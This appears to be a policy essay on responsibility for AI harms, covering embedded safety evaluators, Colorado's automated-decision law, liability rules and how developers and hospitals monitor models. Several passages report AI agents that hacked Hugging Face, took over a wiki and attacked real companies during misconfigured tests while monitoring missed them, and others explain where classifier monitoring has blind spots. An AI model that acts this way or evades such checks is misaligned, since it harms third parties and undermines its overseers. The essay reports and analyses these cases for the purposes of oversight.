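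METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The engagements can be short. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

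In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

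Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord, so a company can apparently keep the promise it made there while giving outsiders much less than its chief executive offered.

Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have tried to give audits a legal basis. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers could then have used certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. This would have given them a strong reason to submit to an audit, but also a reason to choose a lenient certifier, leaving injured people and their families to bear the cost. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have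 required auditors to enrol with the state and allowed members of the public to report their misconduct.

The EU also requires an outside assessment of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Where the AI Office supervises such a system, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to an approved testing body.

| Scheme | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider can see | What follows a bad finding |
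|---|---|---|---|
| EU assessment before sale, for systems under the AI Office | The Commission | Evidence that the system meets the Act's requirements | The provider may not sell the system |
| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | No penalty under the accord |
| Anthropic and METR | The company | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | METR can publish it |
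| OpenAI and its four assessors | The company | Material chosen for each assessment, such as training data and source code | Public reports, under agreed rules on disclosure |

Publication can still hurt a company. But METR can't make Anthropic withdraw a model, whereas an EU regulator with the same evidence could.

### Staffing, payment and timing

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners, who have decades of established practice to draw on.

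Six people can't read everything. Suppose a company carries out 200 training runs a year, one goes badly wrong, and the assessors have time to examine 20. If they choose at random, they have a 10% chance of examining the bad one. If an engineer mentions over lunch that it looked strange, their chances are much better. A small team therefore depends on tips from staff, and OpenAI's approved list probably weakens its programme more than the small number of assessors does.

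Regulators have the same problem. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who set the EU's budget still decide how much it gets. The AI Office can recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules, but it has to pay for investigations that find no violation, and it needs to carry out some of those too.

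The evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report is unusually good, though it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

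By this standard, the new AI schemes are only partly independent. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but it also uses Accenture, a consultancy that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Both companies still decide which evaluators to invite back. The EU's assessment before sale is closer to the Gujarat design, because the provider pays the testing body but the Commission assigns that body and can withdraw the work at once if it performs badly. This arrangement would not apply to the hospital's assistant, because medical device makers normally choose their own testing body.

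A single test can also miss faults that arise before or after it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo carries out embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack supports its argument.

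The greater danger to the hospital comes after the test. If the vendor updates its assistant every month, an annual audit examines one version in twelve. An audit in January would have missed the March update that caused the chest-pain advice. The auditor could do better by checking whether the vendor's alerts work, since those run all year. The auditor could secretly feed the system conversations containing bad advice and see how long the vendor takes to react.

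None of the evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic has been hired to check how hospitals use the companies' models. They study the developers, partly because people worry most about catastrophic risks. Patients still depend on national authorities for that oversight, and those authorities started work so late that legislators postponed the rules.

### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Outsiders can also cause harm. In 2026, some models attacked real companies during misconfigured tests. According to Punto Informatico, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that independent evaluators, as well as several developers, had lost control of AI agents.

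Suppose an outside firm tests how well a model can break into a simulated company's network. The firm mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company instead. The firm set up the test and could have cut the connection, so it is in much the same position as a hospital that runs an assistant carelessly. But the developer chose the firm and supplied the model, possibly without its usual safeguards. The developer could have inspected the set-up first or monitored the model's traffic during the test.

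The company under attack can't tell whether the developer or the evaluator was careless. The simplest arrangement would be for the developer to answer to the victim and the regulator first, then recover some of the cost from the evaluator under their contract. The developer usually has more money and better records. The AI Act is consistent with this arrangement where regulators are concerned, because it places duties on the developers of the largest models and no equivalent duties on evaluators.

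The evaluator should still bear part of the loss, or it would have less reason to check its cables. If it bore all of the loss, a non-profit with a few dozen staff could hardly afford to test dangerous models. Insurance could cover the difference, and an insurer would probably want to see the test environment before selling a policy. The evaluator is also tempted, like the hospital and the vendor, to keep its mistakes quiet, so its contract should require it to report any mistake to the authorities as well as to its client.

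Evaluators can also fail by approving something dangerous. The testing company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, but had to act if it had evidence that the product might not meet the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from the body. EU law now requires surprise audits of the makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years, but an AI triage assistant updated monthly could go through 60 versions in that time.

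## The case for dividing responsibility by fault and control

In the chest-pain case, the developer released a faulty update, and the vendor's staff dismissed an alert that should have exposed it. Suppose the hospital also gave patients the new version without testing it. Any of the three could have prevented the death. Supporters of dividing responsibility argue that each should answer for the death according to how much it was at fault and how much it could control. If the law blamed only one of them, the other two would have less reason to be careful next time.

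*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing responsibility by fault and control, after comparing the EU AI Act with British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance. The developer knows the model best and the deployer knows the use best, but no company in the chain sees the whole system. A law that puts the whole burden on one company therefore makes it liable for things it could neither know nor control.

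Part of the problem is that companies keep what they know confidential. But some risks are unknown to everyone because they arise only when the parts are combined. Suppose the vendor's software alerts a nurse whenever a draft contains the word "emergency", which works well while the model's answers are long. The developer then updates the model to give shorter answers, which most customers want. The shorter drafts often omit the word, so fewer of them reach the nurse. Each company made a reasonable choice, and an inspector who examined either product alone would probably find nothing wrong.

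Reed and colleagues would still hold the deploying organisation primarily responsible, because it runs the service in which the AI acts. They also want its suppliers to have duties, and British financial regulation offers one model. The regulator requires a bank that outsources its IT to ensure that the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. A single hospital has little power to demand such terms from a vendor, but if a health regulator required every hospital to obtain them, a vendor that refused would lose the whole market. Microsoft, which sells AI services to regulated firms, funded the research. The proposal would give companies like Microsoft more duties, but they probably benefit from keeping the customer primarily responsible.

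Dividing responsibility by fault can also discourage monitoring, as reporting deadlines can. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that barely monitors its systems can plead ignorance. A fault rule therefore has to treat failure to monitor as a fault in itself.

### Many hands

Finding the responsible person in a large organisation was difficult long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams of programmers build software, often from parts that other companies wrote. When it harms someone, there may be no single person who caused the harm, intended it or could have foreseen it.

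One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, poor testing and the removal of hardware safeguards that earlier models had. The manufacturer also responded slowly when hospitals reported accidents. Nissenbaum worried that, because no one was wholly responsible in such cases, people would conclude that no one was responsible at all.

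A person isn't less to blame for a harm because others contributed to it. Thompson asked what each individual contributed, what they knew and what they could have done differently. A programmer who skipped a test is just as careless if a colleague skipped another one. Blame doesn't have to be divided like a fixed sum of damages, so several people can each deserve a great deal of it.

Dividing responsibility by fault and control works only if someone can find out who did what. Naming the person in charge of each task before anything goes wrong helps, and the EU's code of practice requires the largest model developers to do this. Nissenbaum also favoured strict liability for some software, under which the producer pays for harm caused by a defect even if nobody can prove carelessness. The injured person then doesn't have to work out which of the many people involved made the mistake.

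### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could know how it would behave and control it. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour while it is in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. If it harms somebody, it may be unfair to blame anyone, even if investigators know exactly what everyone did.

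One reply is that people can foresee a type of failure without being able to predict each instance. A dog's owner doesn't know whom it will bite but can keep it on a lead. The hospital can't know which patient will get bad advice, but it knows that some will, and it can decide which complaints the assistant may handle. Matthias's premise also doesn't fit many of today's products well. Most language models don't retrain themselves while in use, so a person decides when to release each new version. The premise fits AI agents better, because their behaviour can drift as they accumulate notes and instructions.

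At least one regulator has rejected the responsibility gap as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. The Dutch data-protection regulator replied that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

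But this reply does not close the gap completely. Suppose the developer, vendor and hospital all take every reasonable precaution, and the assistant still gives one patient fatal advice. No one is at fault, so a law based only on fault would leave the family with nothing. Covering such a case would require strict liability or some form of insurance.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists and lawyers have a more practical way to divide duties. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It can do this by putting the burden on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, often called the "cheapest cost avoider".

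Suppose 200 hospitals use the same assistant, and each expects it to cause $20,000 of harm a year, which adds up to $4 million across all of them. For $1 million a year, the developer can fix the fault behind 60% of the harm. Each hospital can also spend $5,000 a year on a local check that halves whatever harm remains.

| Precautions | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
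| None | 0 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Local checks alone | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Developer's fix alone | $1.0 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Both | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |

The fix alone is the cheapest option. Once the developer has made it, each hospital expects $8,000 of harm, so a $5,000 check would save only $4,000. But hospitals differ, and one that uses the assistant all night might expect $80,000 of harm before the fix and $32,000 after it. The check would save that hospital $16,000, so it would be worth the $5,000. In general, the check saves 0.5 × 0.4 × *H*, where *H* is the harm a hospital expected before the fix, so it is worth its cost when *H* is more than $25,000.

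The example also shows why holding only one party liable can be a mistake. If only hospitals had to pay for the harm, no hospital would commission the fix, because it would cost $1 million and save that hospital $12,000. The 200 hospitals could buy it together for $5,000 each, but each would be better off if the others paid. If only the developer had to pay for the harm, it would make the fix, but the busy hospital would have no financial reason to run its check.

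A court can give both the developer and the hospital the right incentive by finding them at fault when they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of this kind in 1947. Under this test, the developer would be at fault for not making the fix, and the busy hospital would be at fault for not running the check. An ordinary hospital would not be at fault for skipping the check once the developer had made the fix.

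The calculation depends on numbers that the parties rarely have. If the fix removed 40% of the harm instead of 60%, the total with the fix would be $3.4 million, and the local checks alone would be cheaper. They would also be cheaper if the assistant had 100 customers instead of 200. The developer may not know how much harm its customers see, and the customers can't tell how much of it a fix would remove. A regulator that collected figures from both could make a better estimate, but it would still have to assign a dollar value to patients' lives.

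Even if every estimate were exact, the cheapest solution would leave $1.6 million of harm a year. If the developer has made the fix and no hospital's check is worth its cost, nobody is at fault, and the people who are harmed bear the loss. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding who should prevent harm than for deciding who should pay for it.

### Colorado's attempt to split the duties

Colorado wrote divided responsibility into law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May. The governor signed it five days later. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

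The act covers software that uses personal data to score, rank, recommend or otherwise help decide something about an individual. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. The software's output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

The act largely wouldn't apply to the symptom assistant. It exempts hospitals subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and their vendors from most of its duties, although the hospital would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology. The exemption doesn't cover employment. Suppose a private hospital in Denver buys software that scores applicants for nursing jobs and automatically rejects anyone who scores below 50.

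The software's vendor is a developer under the act and must give the hospital documents that describe:

- the intended uses, and the uses known to be harmful or inappropriate
- the categories of training data, as far as the vendor knows them
- the known limitations, including when the hospital should not use the software
- how to use and monitor the software, and how to carry out human review

The vendor must also supply the information that the hospital needs for its notices to applicants. It can leave out trade secrets, but it must tell the hospital when it does. When it releases an update that is likely to change the scores materially, it must notify the hospital "within a reasonable time". The act doesn't require advance notice, so the new version might score a few hundred applicants before the hospital hears about it.

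The company that made the underlying language model may have no obligations to the hospital. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for such decisions, and not if somebody built it into the software without its knowledge. Mondaq's *Colorado Proposes Detailed Rules Implementing New ADMT And Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes rules the state proposed in August that would require "midstream" developers to collect documentation from the companies above them in the chain and pass it on to those below.

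Before using the software, the hospital must clearly tell applicants that it will do so. A prominent notice on the application page is enough. If the software contributes to a rejection, the hospital must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the product's name, version and developer, and the types of personal data it used.

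A rejected applicant can then ask to correct false data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act's definition of meaningful human review requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. A recruiter who only confirmed that the score of 43 was below 50 would not satisfy the definition, but one who read the application and the references might.

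This definition is stronger in some ways than the EU's oversight rules because it covers what the reviewer must do as well as what they must be able to do. But an applicant has to ask for the review, and by then the hospital may have filled the job. Reviewing one application at a time is also a poor way to find bias, as the University of Washington's hiring experiment suggested.

### What the 2024 act would have required

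Colorado passed a much more demanding law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what legislators dropped. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year, and companies would have had to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days.

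The old law also rewarded care by giving a company a defence against the attorney general if it followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and found and fixed its violations through testing, feedback or internal review. Jones Walker advise clients to keep such programmes as good practice, although the statute no longer rewards them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), industry had criticised the old law as too complex and burdensome, and the governor asked for changes when he signed it.

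Legislators removed most of the duties that would have made someone look for bias across many decisions. The vendor must now explain how to monitor the software, but the new act doesn't require the hospital to follow that advice. The hospital must keep records for three years, which could help an investigator. Of the four duties, the act covers telling people and correcting individual decisions, and it leaves monitoring largely to the deployer's judgement.

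Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must normally give the company 60 days to correct it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general's department published draft rules in August and October to fill in the details. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft contained a presumption that affects almost any employer with a scoring tool. If a manager saw the tool's score and made a matching decision, the tool was presumed to have materially influenced the decision, even if the manager had interviewed every candidate. The employer could try to prove otherwise.

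Under the same draft, an employer remained responsible if it hired from a shortlist that a staffing firm's software had produced. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that, in general, other companies in the chain have to supply information, but whoever makes the decision keeps the deployer's duties. This is close to what Reed and colleagues recommend.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing on 26 October disagreed about the presumption. Some wanted the department to ask whether the manager had relied on the software, because a person and a machine can independently reach the same answer. That is fair in principle, but usually only the manager could testify to having decided independently, and people who follow a biased recommendation often don't realise it.

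Businesses also asked for more time. The department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was vague and not binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

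The department adopted its rules in the second half of November. They cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can refuse a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The rules become final only after the attorney general issues a formal opinion on them and the state publishes them.

A lawsuit could still delay enforcement. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued to block the 2024 act, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the case continued. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the federal court to block the new act. The attorney general can't enforce the new act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. As of 27 November, it was uncertain whether xAI would make the request.

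The pause could have a lasting effect because the court order, as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, covers any violation that occurs before the 14 days are over. A company that ignores the act in January might escape a penalty even if the court upholds the act in March. But the order restricts only the attorney general. It doesn't prevent a rejected applicant from suing for discrimination under Colorado's older laws, and the new act changes how courts divide the blame in those suits.

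### Who pays for discrimination

Suppose a 58-year-old nurse sues the Denver hospital for age discrimination. The vendor trained its software on the applications of nurses who stayed for at least ten years, so the software gave lower scores to people close to retirement. The hospital set its cut-off score at 50 without checking who it would exclude.

Under section 1707 of the act, the court must allocate fault between the vendor and the hospital. It might decide that the vendor was 60% at fault, because it chose the training data, and the hospital 40%, because it chose the cut-off. There is no formula for this split, and each company will present evidence against the other. If the vendor had warned in its documents that the software underrated older applicants, the hospital's share would probably be much larger.

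The vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. If the hospital had used the same scores to decide which of its nurses to dismiss, and the vendor had done nothing to suggest that use, the vendor would not be liable. This is reasonable, since the vendor couldn't have tested for a use it knew nothing about. Like the EU's rules on intended purpose, this limit also gives vendors a reason to describe their products narrowly, in their advertising as well as in the manual.

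The act also limits what the two companies can agree between themselves. A powerful vendor might insist on an indemnity, a contract term that requires the hospital to reimburse it for any damages. Such a term is void if it covers the vendor's own part in unlawful discrimination, and the hospital can't shift its own part to the vendor either. Without this rule, the hospital could end up paying the 60% that the court assigned to the vendor, and the vendor would have little reason to choose better training data. A vendor that has supplied the required documents can still obtain an indemnity for uses it never intended.

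The position is less clear for the hospital's patients. The exemption for health organisations doesn't list section 1707, so the fault rules may apply if the hospital's software discriminates against a patient. But the exemption lists the section that defines "developer" and "deployer", so a court would have to decide what those words mean without it. Section 1707 also deals only with discrimination, so if the symptom assistant gave equally bad advice to everyone, the act would not affect how a court divided the damages.

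### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the court awards the nurse $100,000 and the vendor has gone bankrupt. Under relative fault alone, she can collect only the hospital's share. Joint and several liability lets her collect the whole sum from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover the other's share.

| Rule | Hospital pays | Vendor pays | Nurse receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fault alone | $40,000 | 0 | $40,000 |
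| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |

If both companies were solvent, the nurse would receive $100,000 under either rule, and the hospital would end up paying $40,000. The rules differ only in who bears the loss when one company can't pay. The nurse, who did nothing wrong, bears it under relative fault, while the hospital bears it under joint and several liability by paying $60,000 more than its share.

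The best argument for making the hospital pay is that it chose the vendor. It could have examined the vendor's accounts or asked for proof of insurance, whereas the nurse had no say in which software would score her. If applicants bore the loss when a vendor couldn't pay their claims, the hospital might also be tempted to buy from a cheaper vendor with no money to cover them.

The argument weakens as the hospital's share of the fault falls. A hospital that was 5% at fault could have to pay the full $100,000 because it was the only party with money. Hospitals might then buy only from the largest vendors, making it harder for a small company with a better product to compete. Some states have therefore compromised. Texas, for example, generally imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant that was more than 50% at fault. Under that rule, the Denver hospital, which was 40% at fault,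 would pay only its own share, and the nurse would still lose $60,000.

Colorado's new act doesn't create joint and several liability, but preserves it where existing law allows it. Since 1986, defendants in the state's injury cases have mostly had to pay only their own share of the damages. If a court treated the nurse's claim the same way, she would get $40,000. Insurance could make up the difference without charging the hospital for the vendor's mistakes. The act allows but doesn't require companies to insure against such claims, so a hospital that wants this protection for its applicants has to ask for it in the contract.

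## What developers, deployers and outsiders can each see of a running system

A court dividing blame for a death has to decide who could have noticed the fault in time. In the chest-pain case, the developer knew what it had changed in the model, the vendor had the alert, and the hospital knew which patients had come back by ambulance. Each had some evidence that the update had made the advice dangerous, but not enough to be sure.

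What each party can see depends on its contracts and on where the software runs. The table shows the usual position.

| | Model developer | Vendor | Hospital | Regulator or outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Those that pass through its servers, if it may store them | Those its product handles, if it may store them | Its own patients' conversations | What a company hands over, or answers to their own test questions |
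| Model internals | Yes | Only if the model is open-weight | Only if the model is open-weight | By agreement, or if the model is open-weight |
| Surrounding workflow | Very little | Its own software | Yes, including what the nurse did with each draft | Through inspections and interviews |
| Outcomes | Almost never | Only if hospitals report them | For patients who return | Death and hospital records, if a health authority holds them |
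| Patterns across customers | Across every product that uses its servers | Across its own customers | No | Only by combining reports |

Even the first row has exceptions. Vanderbilt's system uses an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud. Under such an arrangement, the cloud company may hold the record of a patient's question, and the model's developer may never see it.

Model internals are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning first, and a developer can usually read all of that text, while customers may get only a summary. The amount of access people have can greatly affect whether they find a problem. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. But access doesn't guarantee that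 anyone notices a problem in time. OpenAI had full access to its own agents in July, yet its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test that the agents were misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company has since monitored its agents' written reasoning much more closely.

Regulators often learn about a system from its developer. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts investigated ChatGPT, they relied heavily on written statements from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with its employees and the results of the company's own evaluations. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in use when the investigation began, and did not assess later ones. Their findings may still apply to newer models that OpenAI built in a similar way, but someone would have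 to check whether they do.

Independent researchers depend on what a system leaves in public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they reconstructed deleted DseWiki pages from the site's edit history. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so thousands of new ones were easy to spot. A triage assistant leaves no public trail, because its conversations are private.

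### How a developer monitors its model

A developer can check individual conversations, then the accounts behind them, and finally its users as a whole.

Individual conversations go through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A classifier might give each prompt and answer a score for how likely it is to involve fraud or instructions for a weapon. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the answer or save the conversation for someone to examine. With a low threshold, the developer catches more abuse but also interrupts more innocent users. OpenAI says it combines classifiers with fixed rules, content review and further analysis by people and software, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

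Agents need checks while they work, since one session can include hundreds of actions. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI monitor that can pause a long session. The user can then review the case and decide whether the model should continue, but Yan's experiment suggests that users approve many actions they never asked for.

Account review can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. One request for a social media post against a new data centre is ordinary, but a group of accounts that asks for hundreds of such posts in different voices may be part of a covert campaign. FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of accounts that it linked to Chinese operatives. One group tried to build opposition to American data centres, and the other attacked US tariffs and technological dominance.

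The developer may also want to know what its users do in general, without having its staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to do this in *Clio* (2024), which they tried on a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out personal details.
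2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and the system discards groups that include too few users.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

An analyst might learn that many people ask about chest pain at night, but not who they are or exactly what they wrote. Anthropic has since used Clio for public reports on how people use Claude at work. OpenAI has published a similar study of ChatGPT, using software to classify the messages.

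Since the attacks of summer 2026, developers have also searched their stored records for specific kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That finding is reassuring only if the search would have caught a breach. Anthropic could test this by adding a few invented breaches to the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

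### What the developer can't see

Developers designed much of this monitoring to catch people who misuse a model. A fraud or weapons classifier would not flag an answer that tells a patient having a heart attack to book an appointment. To catch that answer, the developer would need a classifier for bad medical advice and would have to know which of its customers use the model to give medical advice.

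Rao and colleagues report that Clio can't establish with certainty what a user intended. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller could come from a careful parent or from someone planning suicide. Clio also can't directly show what happened after a conversation. The conversation with the chest-pain patient ends when the assistant gives its advice, so it looks the same whether he recovers or dies.

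Hiding individuals also makes rare failures harder to see. Suppose the system discards every group with fewer than 100 users, and 30 patients get dangerous advice about chest pain. Analysts will see those conversations only as part of a larger group, perhaps "questions about heart symptoms", where nothing looks wrong. If the minimum were ten users, the bad advice might form a visible group, but the patients would be easier to identify.

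Some business customers, including those that handle medical records, have contracts under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs. The developer can still run a classifier while it processes a request, if the contract allows it, but it can't review the conversation later or search old records for a newly discovered type of failure. The customer then has to keep the only copy.

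The developer of an open-weight model may have no way to see how it is used. If a hospital runs its own copy, the developer receives neither the prompts nor the outputs, and may not know that the hospital uses the model. This protects patients' privacy, but two hospitals could encounter the same fault without anyone connecting the cases. If the hospital rents the model from a hosting company instead, that company could do some of the monitoring.

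### How a hospital monitors its assistant

A hospital starts with its logs, which need to record the patient's words, the assistant's draft, the nurse's changes, the final advice and the time of each conversation. The logs also need to record which versions of the model and the vendor's instructions were in use, which is easy to overlook. Without this record, the hospital might see advice get worse in March and be unable to link the decline to an update.

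Performance can also drift when no one has changed the software. In winter, more patients have flu, and their coughs and fevers may make more dangerous illnesses harder to spot. Or the hospital might close its evening clinic, so patients can't follow the advice to "see a doctor today". Software can detect a change in the inputs fairly easily, for example by comparing the share of patients who mention a fever this month and last, but the inputs alone don't show whether the answers have become worse.

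To find out whether the system's answers were right, the hospital has to compare a sample of them with what happened to the patients. A nurse could ring patients a week later, or check whether those told to wait appear in the emergency department's records. Some patients won't answer the phone and some will have sought care elsewhere, so the hospital should also record how many outcomes it couldn't establish. Surveys that pop up after a conversation are a poor substitute. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy.

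The hospital then needs a threshold for action. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers have been wrong in the past, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 4%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of cases it has to check is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. In 390 cases, the hospital would expect about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so it could raise the alarm at 13.

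At 20 checks a day, this takes nearly three weeks. If the assistant handles 500 conversations a week, it will have given about 28 more wrong answers than usual by then. If the hospital repeated the test continually, it would get about one false alarm a year. The formula assumes the old rate is exactly 2%. If the hospital has to estimate that rate too, it needs about 900 cases from before the change and 900 from after.

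A hospital can find some faults much sooner by choosing which conversations to check. Suppose chest pain comes up in 5% of conversations, and an update raises the error rate for those patients from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 2.9%, so the hospital would need a random sample of about 1,700 cases to detect the change, which would take 85 days at 20 a day. If it checks only conversations about chest pain, 14 cases are enough, with an alarm at two errors, and it would have those cases in about four days. But the hospital must decide in advance which complaints to check this way, so it still needs a random sample to find faults it didn't expect.

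An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. Rao and colleagues recorded a complaint that organisations often have no clear plan for responding when they detect an anomaly. The hospital could decide, for example, that after two errors about chest pain, all such conversations go straight to a nurse, the head of the emergency department reads both cases the same day, and the vendor gets copies. A single answer that could have killed someone should probably trigger the same response, even if the system's answers are good on average.

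Monitoring also misses tools that the hospital doesn't know about. Participants in the workshops described employees who use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved service. If a nurse pastes a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital's logs won't show it, though the chatbot's developer may have a record.

### Failures too rare for one hospital

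Some failures are so rare that even a careful hospital will probably not see one for months. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, that chance reaches 95% after about 30,000 conversations. A hospital with 500 conversations a week would need 60 weeks to reach that number, even if it checked every one, and the vendor would probably have changed the model several times by then. A developer that pools conversations from 200 such hospitals would need about two days.

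This is the strongest argument for monitoring by developers, but it assumes that they recognise every failure they meet. A developer that recognises only 30% of them still needs only about 100,000 conversations, or one week. But if it recognises none, because the advice looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know what happened to the patient, more conversations won't help. The hospital may recognise the failure from a single conversation if the patient comes back by ambulance.

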